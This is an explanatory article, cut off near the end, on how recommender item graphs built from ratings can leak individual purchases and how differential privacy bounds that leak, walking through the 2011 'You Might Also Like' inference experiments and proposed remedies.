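# How relationship graphs learned from ratings and behaviour leak private information, and how differential privacy limits the leak

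## Relationship graphs learned from behaviour, and what differential privacy guarantees

A relationship graph is a network of points joined by links. Some graphs record links that people declare, such as friendships on a social network. In a learned relationship graph, a computer works out the links from records of what people rate, buy, watch or click. It links two films when the same people watched both, and two people when they watched much the same films. Shops, streaming services and social networks use these graphs to decide what to recommend. Even a graph that links only films, and names no one, is built from individual people's records, and item graphs of this kind have exposed individual purchases.

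Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave it its present form in 2006. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it a relatively mature technology, which large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use. It also says a lack of standards makes it hard to judge a vendor's claim that its software rules out re-identification. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's response.

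### Four graphs from one table

The raw material is a ratings matrix: a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where a cell holds a rating, a purchase or a view. Most cells are empty. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (2001), point out that even an active customer of a large online bookshop may have bought well under 1% of the catalogue. A toy version with five people and four films is small enough to work through by hand (1 means "watched"):

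| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cai | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user-item graph links each person to each film that person watched. In this example it has nine links and holds exactly the same information as the table, so publishing the graph publishes the data. Recommenders mostly use it as an input. For example, a recommender can follow the link from Eve to W, go back from W to Ann and Ben, and then go from them to X and Y, two films it can suggest to Eve.

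The item graph drops the people and keeps only the films. The simplest weight for a link is the co-count, the number of people who watched both films. Two other common weights start from the same numbers:

| Pair | Co-count | Who watched both | Cosine similarity | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W–X | 1 | Ann | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| W–Y | 1 | Ben | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| W–Z | 0 | nobody | 0 | −0.12 |
| X–Y | 1 | Cai | 0.41 | −0.04 |
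| X–Z | 0 | nobody | 0 | −0.08 |
| Y–Z | 1 | Dee | 0.58 | 0.08 |

*Mixtape Application* (2016), a description of a music and film recommender, points out that raw co-counts make a popular item look similar to everything, because it turns up alongside everything. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the co-count by the square root of the product of the two films' audience sizes. For Y and Z that is 1/√(3 × 1), or 0.58. Covariance instead takes the share of people who watched both films and subtracts the share expected if the two choices were independent. Both measures rank Y–Z as the strongest link in the table, and that link rests entirely on Dee, the only person who watched Z. Correcting for popularity gives more weight to links between rarely watched items, which have the fewest people behind them.

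A blank cell in a table of star ratings does not mean a rating of zero. Sarwar and colleagues therefore also compute correlations over only those users who rated both items, and they offer an "adjusted" cosine that first subtracts each user's average, since some people rate everything high. To predict how a user will rate a new film, they take the most similar films that the user has already rated and average the user's ratings of them, weighted by similarity. In practice a company stores only the k most similar items in each row of the similarity matrix, as described in *recommenderlab* (2022), the manual of a software package for testing recommenders. Sarwar and colleagues found item-based predictions better than the best user-based ones they tried, while *recommenderlab* describes them as slightly worse. Both describe the item-based approach as efficient. Links between items change slowly,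 so a company can compute them ahead of time and look them up when a customer arrives.

A user graph applies the same arithmetic to rows. It links each user to the k users with the most similar records, and the system recommends the films those neighbours liked. Links may go only one way. For example, with cosine similarity and k = 1, Ann and Ben both link to Eve (similarity 0.71), but Eve is equally similar to both and can link back to only one.

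All of these graphs are in current use at very large scale. *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds user-item, user-user and item-item links from clicks, likes, shares and purchases alone, with no declared friendships. Two users get a link if they have engaged with at least a set number of the same items within a recent window of hours. The link's weight is the logarithm of a sum over those shared items, in which stronger kinds of engagement count for more. Item-item links follow the same rule with users and items swapped, plus a popularity correction. The raw graph would have hundreds of trillions of links, but sampling reduces this to hundreds of billions. Meta refreshes the graph every three hours. The system then recommends items that similar users have engaged with, or items similar to those the user has engaged with.

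The fourth graph tries to separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose most people who watch the first film of a trilogy go on to the second, and most who watch the second go on to the third. The first and third films will then show a strong covariance. Yet once one knows whether somebody saw the second film, knowing about the first may add nothing. The precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, captures this. In normally distributed data, a zero in it means that the two variables are independent once all the others are known, and the graph has a link wherever the entry is not zero. (For yes-or-no viewing data a zero means only that no linear association remains.)

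Real data rarely produce exact zeros. The precision matrix of the five-person table has none, so it would link every film to every other. In *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) added a penalty on the total size of the entries, which pushes the weak ones to exactly zero. Their algorithm, the graphical lasso, handled 1,000 variables in about a minute even in the worst cases they tried. In biology, *Functional Splicing Network Reveals Extensive Regulatory Potential of the Core Spliceosomal Machinery* (2014) uses it to reconstruct a network of the cell's gene-splicing machinery. On a ratings matrix, it yields a sparser item graph whose links are less likely to be explained by a third film.

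When a relationship graph is learned from ratings, the ratings matrix is the sensitive data and the graph is computed from it. One person's row can affect many links at once, and a single link can combine the behaviour of millions of people or reflect just one person's. Much of the research on privacy and graphs addresses a different problem, in which somebody holds a network of friendships or payments and wants to hide a link or a person in it. The surveys *Private Graph Data Release* (Li, Purcell and colleagues, 2021) and *Sok* (Mueller, Usynin and colleagues, 2022) mostly treat the graph itself as the sensitive data in this way.

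### The definition

Let D be a dataset and D′ a neighbouring dataset, meaning one that differs from D in a single unit. The unit may be one rating or everything one person contributed, and the choice decides what the guarantee hides; here, take it to be a person's whole row, present in one dataset and absent from the other. Let M be a computation that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

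Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's row can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small δ. The limit works in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

An exact item graph fails this test for every ε. The co-count of Y and Z is 1 with Dee's row and 0 without it, so the output "1" has probability one with her row and zero without it, and multiplying zero by any finite factor still gives zero. Randomness is therefore necessary, but the definition does not specify where to add it. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call differential privacy "a definition, not an algorithm". Many algorithms can meet the same ε for the same task, and some are far more accurate than others.

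When δ = 0, the factor e^ε limits how much an output can change an observer's belief about whether Dee's row is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability with Dee's row to its probability without it. This ratio always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. For ε = 1, the upper limit is 2.72, so an observer who starts at even odds (50%) can end at no more than 2.72 to 1 (73%) and no less than 27%. One who starts at 10% can rise to at most 23%.

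This limit holds whatever else the observer knows. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) proves a version of it that applies even if the observer knows every other row of the table. He compares the observer's beliefs after seeing the output with the beliefs the observer would hold if the same output had come from data without the target. The statistical distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, is at most 2ε. He also proves a rough converse, so differential privacy is close to the weakest condition that guarantees such a limit.

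The scale of ε is exponential, which makes it easy to misread. At ε = 0.1, even odds can rise only to 52.5%. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and even odds can in principle become near certainty. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but often accept 10 when training large neural networks. When ε is large, the mathematical guarantee alone does not offer much reassurance, though an attack may still fail because the bound covers the worst case over all datasets and outputs.

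δ can be read as the chance that the ε limit fails, so it has to be very small. A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full row satisfies the definition once δ reaches 1/n, even though it is clearly not private. Li and colleagues note that δ is typically below one over the number of records, and Karmitsa and colleagues recommend making it much smaller than that. With a million users and δ = 10⁻⁶, the definition still allows one person to be exposed on average in the worst case.

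### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of randomness needed depends on how much one unit can change the result. The sensitivity of a computation is the largest change in its output between any two neighbouring datasets. A single co-count has sensitivity 1, since a person either watched both films or did not. For a list of numbers, analysts usually measure the change by adding up the absolute changes (L1 sensitivity) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (L2 sensitivity). In the toy example, someone who watched all four films would add 1 to each of the six co-counts, so the full list has L1 sensitivity 6 and L2 sensitivity √6, about 2.45. Nobody in the table watched more than two films, but this doesn't lower the sensitivity, because the maximum is taken over all possible datasets. If one person's effect has no upper limit, analysts impose one by clipping, which means cutting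 large contributions down to a fixed size before computing anything.

The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to each number, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall exponentially. The distribution's scale b is the L1 sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times b. The mechanism works because shifting the curve by a distance d changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(d/b). For example, if only the co-count of Y and Z is released, with ε = 1, then b is also 1. The true count is 1 with Dee in the data and 0 without. An output of 0.5 is equally likely in both cases because it is halfway between the two counts. An output of 1.4 is 0.4 from the first count and 1.4 from the second, so it is e (about 2.72) times as likely with Dee as without, which is the most that ε = 1 permits.

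The noise here has a standard deviation of 1.4, larger than the count it protects. For two films with 10,000 viewers in common, the same noise would make no visible difference. The size of the noise depends on the sensitivity and ε, not on the number of people in the data, so it mostly reduces accuracy for rare items.

The Gaussian mechanism instead adds noise from the normal distribution, scaled to the L2 sensitivity. A common rule sets the standard deviation at the L2 sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), divided by ε. Normal noise cannot meet the pure definition because the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit far into the tails; δ allows for those rare cases. The common rule also adds somewhat more noise than necessary. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) restates an exact characterisation that Balle and Wang found in 2018. For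 ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact calculation gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 times the sensitivity, compared with 4.8 under the common rule.

Laplace noise is smaller when one person can affect only a few counts, and Gaussian noise is smaller when one person can affect many. For the six co-counts at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 8.5 on each count, and Gaussian noise, by the common rule, has one of 11.9. Gaussian noise becomes the smaller of the two from twelve counts upwards, because L1 sensitivity grows in proportion to the number of counts and L2 sensitivity only with its square root. A person who watched 100 films contributes to 4,950 pairs. Hiding that contribution requires noise on every count with a standard deviation of about 7,000 for Laplace or about 340 for Gaussian. This is a large part of why researchers working with big tables of similarities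 tend to accept a δ above zero.

### Repeated releases and further processing

Privacy losses add up across releases. If a company releases one graph under (ε₁, δ₁) and a second graph from the same data under (ε₂, δ₂), the pair satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). The ε values add because each release can multiply the odds by up to e^ε, and multiplying these factors adds their exponents. Each release therefore uses part of what is called a privacy budget.

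Some outputs point towards the target's presence and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel. Simple addition ignores this and treats every release as if it pushed the observer's odds as far as possible in the same direction. The advanced composition theorem accounts for the cancellation. It bounds the total for k releases at ε each by √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1), in exchange for an extra δ′. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem gives about 5.9 and simple addition gives 10. For five such releases, the theorem gives about 1.1 and simple addition gives 0.5, so the theorem helps only when there are many releases. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes the simple sum as a dramatic overestimate in practice. Engineers now mostly use "privacy accountants", programs that track the loss more closely.

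Privacy losses do not add when the releases come from separate groups of people, because each person incurs only the loss from the release that includes their row. A streaming service could build one item graph for each country, and each viewer would incur the privacy loss of a single graph. Splitting the films by genre would not have the same effect, because one person may watch several genres.

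Further processing of a differentially private output does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose someone applies any function to the noisy co-counts. Each possible result corresponds to a set of noisy co-counts, and the definition already limits how much one row can change the probability of that set. A company can therefore round negative counts up to zero, keep only each film's strongest links, group the films into clusters or give the whole graph to a stranger, and the original ε and δ still hold.

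The rule applies only if the later steps do not go back to the raw data, a condition that is easy to break when building a graph. Cosine similarity divides each co-count by a term that depends on the audience sizes of the two films. If the co-counts are noisy but the audience sizes are exact, the result no longer depends only on private outputs, so the audience sizes also need noise and their own share of the privacy budget.

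Mironov and McSherry, in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009), built a recommender around this rule, using film ratings that Netflix had released for a public competition. They split several leading algorithms into two phases. The first, a learning phase, computes correlations from everyone's ratings under differential privacy. The second combines these noisy correlations with one user's own ratings to make recommendations for that user. The second phase causes no further privacy loss for anyone else in the data. It uses the user's own ratings without noise, which is harmless as long as only that user sees the result.

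### Who adds the noise

In the central model, which we have assumed so far, a data holder sees the true table and adds noise before releasing anything. This protects people from anyone who sees only the output, but not from the data holder or anyone who breaks into its systems. Karmitsa and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume the holder is trustworthy, and cite a 2018 Google+ bug that exposed the data of 52.5 million users.

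In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, so the collector never sees the true data. The oldest method, randomised response, dates from surveys in the 1960s. Each person is asked a sensitive yes-or-no question and flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. The collector can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. Among 1,000 people, about 500 answer truthfully and about 250 say "yes" because of the second coin. If 550 people say "yes", then about 300 of the 500 truthful answers are "yes", which implies about 600 among all 1,000 people.

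The coin method makes the count less accurate. At the same ε, a central data holder could publish the count with an error of about 1.3 people, while the coin method has an error of about 27 people in a survey of 1,000 and about 870 in a survey of a million. More generally, according to Vadhan, the error in an estimated share of n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n in the central model but only to 1/√n under randomised response.

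Cryptography offers a compromise between the two. People split their data among several servers, none of which can read it alone, and the servers jointly compute a total with noise already added. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) uses this approach for a family of statistics computed over groups of records, because a single shared noise term distorts the result far less than separate noise on every record. The servers must not collude, and the system is more complicated to run.

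Most deployments of differential privacy use the central model. In the list of deployments on the blog "Ted is writing things", Apple stands out for using the local model. To learn new words for its keyboard suggestions, Apple sets ε at 16 per user per day, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million.

Learned graphs are a hard case for the local model because a link depends on two cells of the same row. Suppose Dee, who watched Y and Z, applies the coin method to each of the four films. Dee's noisy row shows both Y and Z with probability 9/16, compared with 1/16 for somebody who watched neither. The total ε for the four answers is 4 × ln 3, or about 4.4. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, the same method would add about 2,500 films that Dee never watched.

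## How a public item-similarity graph can reveal one person's purchases

An online shop's "customers who bought this item also bought" lists are the public part of its item graph. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that someone who watches these lists change can sometimes work out what a particular customer bought. The observer must already know something about the customer (auxiliary information), such as which products that person has reviewed in public, but doesn't need fake accounts or access to customers' records.

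### One new film in the five-person table

In the example with five people and four films, Ann has watched W and X. Suppose she now watches Z, and nobody else watches anything. Only the links between Z and the other films change:

| Pair | Co-count | Cosine similarity | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| W–Z | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.41 | −0.12 → −0.04 |
| X–Z | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.50 | −0.08 → 0.04 |
| Y–Z | 1 → 1 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.08 → −0.04 |

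An observer who knows that Ann has watched W and X can deduce that she has also watched Z. The co-count of W and X is 1, so Ann is the only person who has watched both. The links W–Z and X–Z have risen together. If the site also publishes audience sizes, the observer can see that Z has gained one viewer and no other film has gained any. That viewer must have caused both rises, so the viewer has watched both W and X and must be Ann.

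The observer must compare the old and new graphs to prove this, because three different people could account for the links W–X, W–Z and X–Z in the new graph alone. On a real site, many people buy things between two updates, so the observer can rarely be certain and has to look for changes that the target's purchase would explain better than chance.

### Covariances and ranked lists

Covariances are especially revealing because one person's effect on them is easy to calculate. Suppose a site has n users and a fraction p of them have item s. When one user adds a new item, that item's covariance with s rises by (1 − p)/n if the user already has s, and falls by p/n if not. In the example, the covariance rises by 0.08 for W and 0.12 for X, and falls by 0.12 for Y. With a million users, the change is at most one millionth, but a computer can still detect it if the site publishes enough decimal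 places and little else has changed.

The covariance version of the method compares snapshots of the matrix. For each item the target might have chosen, the program counts the known items whose covariance with it has risen. If both the number and the share of such items pass set thresholds, the program infers that the target chose the item. However, a site may update different parts of the matrix on different days. If the known items are also new to the target's record, their covariances with each other should rise too. The program uses those rises to tell which known items the matrix already includes, and ignores the rest.

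Most sites publish only ranked lists, but these can also change when someone watches an item. Before Ann watches Z, it is last in the lists for W and X. Afterwards, it is first in X's list and tied for first in W's. In Y's list, it drops from first place to a tie. In the simplest attack on ranked lists, the attacker starts with items the target is known to have bought and counts how many of their lists a candidate item has entered or moved up in. If the count is high enough, the attacker infers that the target bought the candidate too.

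Some rises are stronger evidence than others. Calandrino and colleagues give the example of a film that rises in the lists of both the first and second seasons of "The Office". Nearly everyone who watched one season also watched the other, so the second rise adds little. Rises in the lists of items from different genres are better evidence, because fewer people have that combination of items.

### Why rare items and small sites leak most

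The main obstacle for the observer is other people's activity. Suppose 100 people watch a popular film today, and 10% of users have seen each film that the observer knows the target has watched. On average, ten of the 100 will have seen each known film, so all the links are likely to rise whether or not the target was among them. Suppose instead that two people other than the target watch an obscure film, and only one user in 1,000 has seen each known film. The chance that these two raise a given link is about 0.2%, so if tastes were independent, the chance that they raise three links would be about one in 125 million. Tastes cluster, so the real chance is higher, but three simultaneous rises would still be strong evidence that the target watched the film.

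Rare items also move further in the rankings. If two films have ten viewers each, the first person to watch both raises their cosine similarity from zero to about 0.1. If they have 100,000 viewers each, one more shared viewer raises it by about 0.00001. The lower places in a list change most easily, because the scores there are low and a single purchase can reorder them.

The same reasoning applies to the size of a site. If a site has 100 times as many users with the same habits, 100 times as many strangers will choose any given item each day. In a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Narayanan (2011) calls users of larger sites "much safer" for this reason.

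In *Thwarting Passive Privacy Attacks in Collaborative Filtering*, Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan (2014) relate the risk to how many people share the items the observer knows about. If only the target has that combination, the observer can connect a change in the graph to one person. But a larger group does not always protect its members. If ten people share the known items and all ten buy the same new product, an observer who infers the purchase is right about every one of them.

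### How the researchers tested the method

Calandrino and colleagues tried the method on four live websites and on a simulated recommender built from Netflix ratings:

| System | Published data | Targets | Known about each target | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, volunteers | Covariances between answers | 5 | 15 answers | One update cycle, about 2–3 weeks |
| Hunch, simulated users | Covariances between answers | 8 | 30 answers | One update cycle, about 2–3 weeks |
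| LibraryThing | Two ranked lists per book | 3 | 200 books | 4 months |
| Last.fm | Up to 250 similar tracks, with scores | 9 | 500 most-played tracks | 6 months, with one update |
| Amazon | 10 related items, plus sales ranks | 539 active reviewers | About 120 reviewed items on average | 1 month |
| Netflix simulation | 50 related films, with scores | About 1,570 | A random half of their ratings, at least 100 | 1 month |

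The attack was evaluated on yield, the number of inferences the program makes, and accuracy, the share that are correct. Stricter thresholds raise accuracy and lower yield. A single reliable inference may do harm by revealing an illness, and a series of doubtful ones may do harm if an insurer or employer acts on suspicion.

### Hunch

Hunch was a website that asked people multiple-choice questions about themselves and used the answers to recommend things. Anyone could use its API to download the covariance between any two possible answers. There were about 5,000 possible answers, which form about 12.5 million pairs.

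The researchers gave each of the five volunteers 20 questions, each with at least four possible answers. They treated 15 of each volunteer's answers as known to the attacker and tried to infer the other five. They also created nine simulated users with 40 questions each, 30 known and ten secret, but discarded one because of a data collection error. To make these users realistic, they drew each answer at random according to how often real users gave it. If 42% of real users had answered "North America" to a question, the simulated user had a 42% chance of giving that answer.

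When the program had to infer an answer to every secret question, it was right 78% of the time for the simulated users. It did better on questions that few other people were answering. When the researchers tuned it for accuracy instead, it inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without any errors. These are the paper's best results, but the sample was small, with 25 secret answers from the volunteers and 80 from the simulated users.

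Hunch was also unusually easy to attack. The site published exact numbers, and the attacker could choose which questions to ask. In the scenario Calandrino and colleagues describe, the attacker sends a user links to particular questions, and the user answers them all at once. They don't say how the attacker would persuade anyone to do this. A shop's customers, by contrast, buy things at unpredictable times, and the shop usually publishes rankings without exact covariances.

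### Inference compared with prediction

A recommender can often predict what people like even when its data contains nothing about them. To check that their inference program was doing something different, Calandrino and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian predictor on the simulated Hunch users. The predictor used the same published statistics, but only to estimate which secret answer was most likely given the known ones. It got 27 of the 80 secret answers right (33.75%), while the inference program got 59 right (73.75%). The program's score is slightly below the 78% above, which came from a different setting.

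The predictor relied on patterns among all users, so it would have worked about as well if the target had never joined Hunch. The inference program relied on how the covariances changed after the target answered, so it needed the target's answers to be in the data. The gap of 40 percentage points between the two programs therefore measures how much the target's participation revealed.

The researchers drew each simulated user's answer to a question from the overall distribution for that question, so the user's known answers held no real clues to the secret ones. This makes the test clean but puts the predictor at a disadvantage. Real people's answers are related, so a predictor would probably do better on them, and the 40-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how far inference beats prediction for real users.

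The simulation on Netflix data provides better evidence on this point because it used real people's film choices. A predictor would typically have ranked the films that the program correctly inferred outside the target's top 1,000, out of 17,770 films. The program was therefore finding choices that would have been hard to predict from the target's known tastes. It could also infer roughly when the target had made them, which is very hard to predict.

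### LibraryThing, Last.fm and Amazon

LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, had more than a million members at the time. For each book, it published a list of common related books and a list of obscure ones. The three targets were very active users, adding 30 to 40 books a month. With loose thresholds, the program made 58 inferences per user, half of them correct, and with strict thresholds it made six, 90% of them correct. At that rate of adding books, each user would have added roughly 120 to 160 over the four months, so the strict setting exposed only a few percent of them.

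Many of the errors came from public libraries, which also had accounts on LibraryThing, some with thousands of books. If a library owned all the target's known books and bought a new one, the lists changed as if the target had bought it.

The music service Last.fm was harder to attack. It had over 30 million monthly users and tended not to publish similarity lists for unpopular tracks, though those lists would have revealed the most. It allowed at most two tracks by the same artist in a list and rescaled the similarity scores so that the top one was always 1. Last.fm normally updated its lists about once a month, but it was changing its algorithm during the test, and the researchers saw only one update, after about four months. By then, millions of other people's listening had also affected the lists.

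The researchers trained a machine-learning program on the other test users to tell real signals from noise. It used 16 features, such as how far a track had moved and how popular the known tracks were. For one user, loose thresholds gave 557 correct inferences out of 2,612, an accuracy of 21.3%. Strict thresholds raised accuracy to 70% but gave only seven correct inferences. For another user, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 34.1% as the number of correct inferences fell from 210 to 31. At a setting where five of the nine users had at least 100 correct inferences each, accuracy was above 31% for only one of them.

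For Amazon, the researchers started with 999 prolific reviewers and followed those who had reviewed something recently. Every day they downloaded a list of the ten items most closely related to each product these people had reviewed. They also tracked sales ranks. If A and B become more similar, somebody who owned A may have bought B, or the reverse. A sudden jump in B's sales rank suggests that B was the new purchase.

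The program made 290,182 inferences in a month, or about 540 for each active reviewer. Most of these must have been wrong, because hardly anyone buys that many different things in a month. Only 787 had support from at least five known items. Amazon does not disclose purchases, so the researchers could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the product. They describe three such cases, with names and some details changed:

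- "Mr. Smith" had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. Another such film entered the lists of five products he had reviewed, and its sales rank went from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. He reviewed it within a month.
- "Ms. Brown" had reviewed several R&B albums. An older R&B album entered the lists of two of them and rose in the list of a third, while its sales rank went from over 70,000 to under 15,000. She reviewed it within two months.
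- "Mr. Grant" seemed to like action and fantasy stories. A fairly recent fantasy film rose in two lists and entered a third, around the time its sales rank improved from just under 35,000 to under 15,000. He reviewed it within a month.

In all three cases the product matched the customer's known tastes, so a prolific reviewer might well have bought and reviewed it anyway. The cases make it plausible that the method can work on Amazon, but they don't show how often it does. The 2011 experiment did not measure accuracy on Amazon, so Chen and colleagues were mistaken when they later cited an accuracy of over 90% there.

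### A simulation with Netflix ratings

To test more people, Calandrino and colleagues used the Netflix competition data, which contain 100 million film ratings by 460,000 users. They ignored the star values and recorded only who had rated which film and when. They then built an item graph using cosine similarity, a method Amazon had described using, and updated it daily.

The researchers ran the simulation on random samples of 10,000 users and averaged ten trials. In each trial, the attacker already knew at least 100 ratings from each of about 1,570 users. Together, these users rated about 1,510 more films in the test month, July 2005. The researchers left out days on which a user rated more than five films, because on a day with a hundred ratings even random guesses at popular films would often be right.

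When the program made as many inferences as there were ratings to find, 22% were correct. At 80% accuracy it found 7.5% of the ratings, and at 90% it found 4.5%, or about 68 ratings. At least 95% of the targets therefore had nothing exposed that month at 90% accuracy, and the others could not easily have known that their ratings were exposed.

Cutting the data to 10,000 users made the attack much easier. In the full dataset, dozens of people rated both films in most pairs on the same day (weighting pairs by popularity), so Calandrino and colleagues expected accurate inference to be difficult. The simulated site also published exact similarity scores and each user's total number of ratings. The 4.5% figure therefore applies to a small site that publishes this much detail, and is weak evidence about Netflix itself.

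### Later evidence and what sites publish now

The experiments support the claim that the method can work, but the evidence from live sites comes from very few people. The targets were also unusually exposed, with up to 500 of their past choices known to the attacker. Narayanan writes that, apart from Hunch, the attacks "worked only on a small proportion of users". The method has another limit. As Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, point out, it cannot reveal anything the target did before the observer began watching. (Their own attack reaches earlier behaviour, but requires fake accounts.)

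Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiments on a live site. Hidano and colleagues knew of only two earlier works, including the 2011 paper, that tried to infer people's private behaviour from recommenders. Later researchers have mostly studied other outputs. For example, *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (2022) infers a person's past clicks from the recommendations shown to that person, which are not normally public. Other researchers try to determine whether a given person's data was used to train a recommender. He, Chen and colleagues survey this work in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025).

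Hunch removed the covariances soon after the tests, for unrelated reasons. LibraryThing replaced its recommendation algorithm and changed how it displays the lists, but kept the old recommendations available for comparison (LibraryThing, 2015). Last.fm still gives other programs lists of similar artists and tracks with match scores, according to *LastFM Metadata Provider*, a documentation page for Music Assistant, a home music system that uses them.

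Amazon now gives some businesses more detailed data than the researchers had. Amazon's *Analytics Reports* describes a "Market Basket Analysis" report that lists the products people most often buy together with a seller's own and gives a rank and a percentage for each combination. The public lists in 2011 contained no such percentages. Sellers and vendors who have registered a brand with Amazon can request the report by day, week, month or quarter. If a product sells only a few times a day, one customer's basket could noticeably shift a daily percentage. The documentation mentions no minimum number of buyers, though Amazon may apply one, and no published test has used these reports to identify anyone's purchases.

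### Remedies and their weaknesses

A site can limit the leak by publishing shorter lists. The top entries reflect strong relationships that a single purchase will hardly affect, so cutting the lower ones removes the most revealing part. Shorter lists give users fewer recommendations, however, and the protection is incomplete, since the three Amazon cases came from lists of only ten items.

The site can also update rare items less often, for instance by adding purchases of them to the graph in batches a few times a year. Each update then combines the target's purchase with more purchases by other people. Sales ranks for rare items also need less frequent updates, since one sale can change them. However, the graph will be slow to reflect a sudden rise in an obscure book's popularity. For an item that sells once a year, even a long delay may not add anyone else's purchase to the batch.

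Leaving out rare items is simpler. By 2006 LibraryThing was making recommendations only for works with more than ten copies. LibraryThing's *Recommendations refreshed, improved* (2006) reports that 93,000 of 1.3 million works qualified, and that these still accounted for over 60% of the books in members' collections. But a minimum number of owners for each item does not guarantee a minimum for each link, since two books may each have 50 owners and only one in common. LibraryThing had this rule well before the 2011 experiment, but may have changed it in between.

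Limits on automated access slow data collection. Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day for each access key, and the experiments needed between 500 and 2,500 a day for each target, so an attacker could follow at least two people with one key and could easily get more keys. Stricter limits would hinder legitimate users and do little to stop an attacker interested in a single person.

Sites could avoid linking items from different genres unless the relationship is strong. This protects people with unusual combinations of interests, who are the easiest to single out, but it removes the surprising recommendations that some customers value most. Sites could also let customers keep a purchase out of the system. Amazon already let customers exclude purchases from their own recommendations, mostly so that gifts would not distort them, but those purchases still influenced what other people saw. A complete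 opt-out would protect the purchase, as long as the customer remembered to use it. If many people opted out, the recommendations would get worse for everyone.

Chen and colleagues propose editing the lists directly. Before each update, their program finds every item that has newly appeared in a list or moved up, and the combinations of known items that would let an observer exploit the change. If more than a chosen share of the people with such a combination also have the new item, the program removes the item from one of the lists or moves it back down. With the share set at 10%, an observer should have at most a 10% chance of correctly inferring that someone has the new item. In tests on film ratings from MovieLens and Flixster, most lists stayed intact.

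This is the most systematic of these remedies, but its guarantee depends on what the observer knows. The calculation assumes an observer who knows some of the target's items and compares lists within a fixed period. An observer who also knows that the other people with those items did not buy the new one could do better than 10%. The reported accuracy is also somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues count how many items stay in a list and ignore their order, so moving an item down does not lower the score.

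A site could also add random noise to its figures. In a comment on *You Might Also Like*, the Princeton CITP blog post in which Calandrino introduced the paper, a reader asked whether a site could vary its figures slightly with each query. Calandrino replied that noise would make the inferences harder, but that without a formal guarantee somebody might find a cleverer attack that still worked. If the noise changes with every query, an attacker can average it out by repeating the query. Chen and colleagues tested a different version, in which users add a small amount of uniform noise to their ratings before the site computes the lists. They calculated that an observer could still be certain about some targets.

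## Learning about a person versus learning from a pattern

Differentially private noise would limit what an observer can infer from one customer's effect on an item graph, but the observer could still make guesses from general buying patterns. If most readers of a novel also buy its sequel, anyone who knows that Ann owns the novel can guess that she owns the sequel, even if the shop has no record of her.

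To tell these two kinds of inference apart, remove the target's row from the ratings matrix, rebuild the graph and see whether the observer can still reach the same conclusion. If not, the conclusion depended on the target's own record, and the graph has leaked individual information. If so, the observer has applied a general pattern to facts already known about the target. This is population inference, and it works equally well on someone who never used the service. (The gap between the inference program and the predictor on Hunch was an estimate of individual leakage.)

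### Smoking, cancer and a cluster of films

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) give the standard example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, researchers established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is high, even though his data played no part in their studies. They argue that calling this conclusion a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". His privacy would have been violated if he had been a patient in one of the studies and a published table had let somebody work out his diagnosis.

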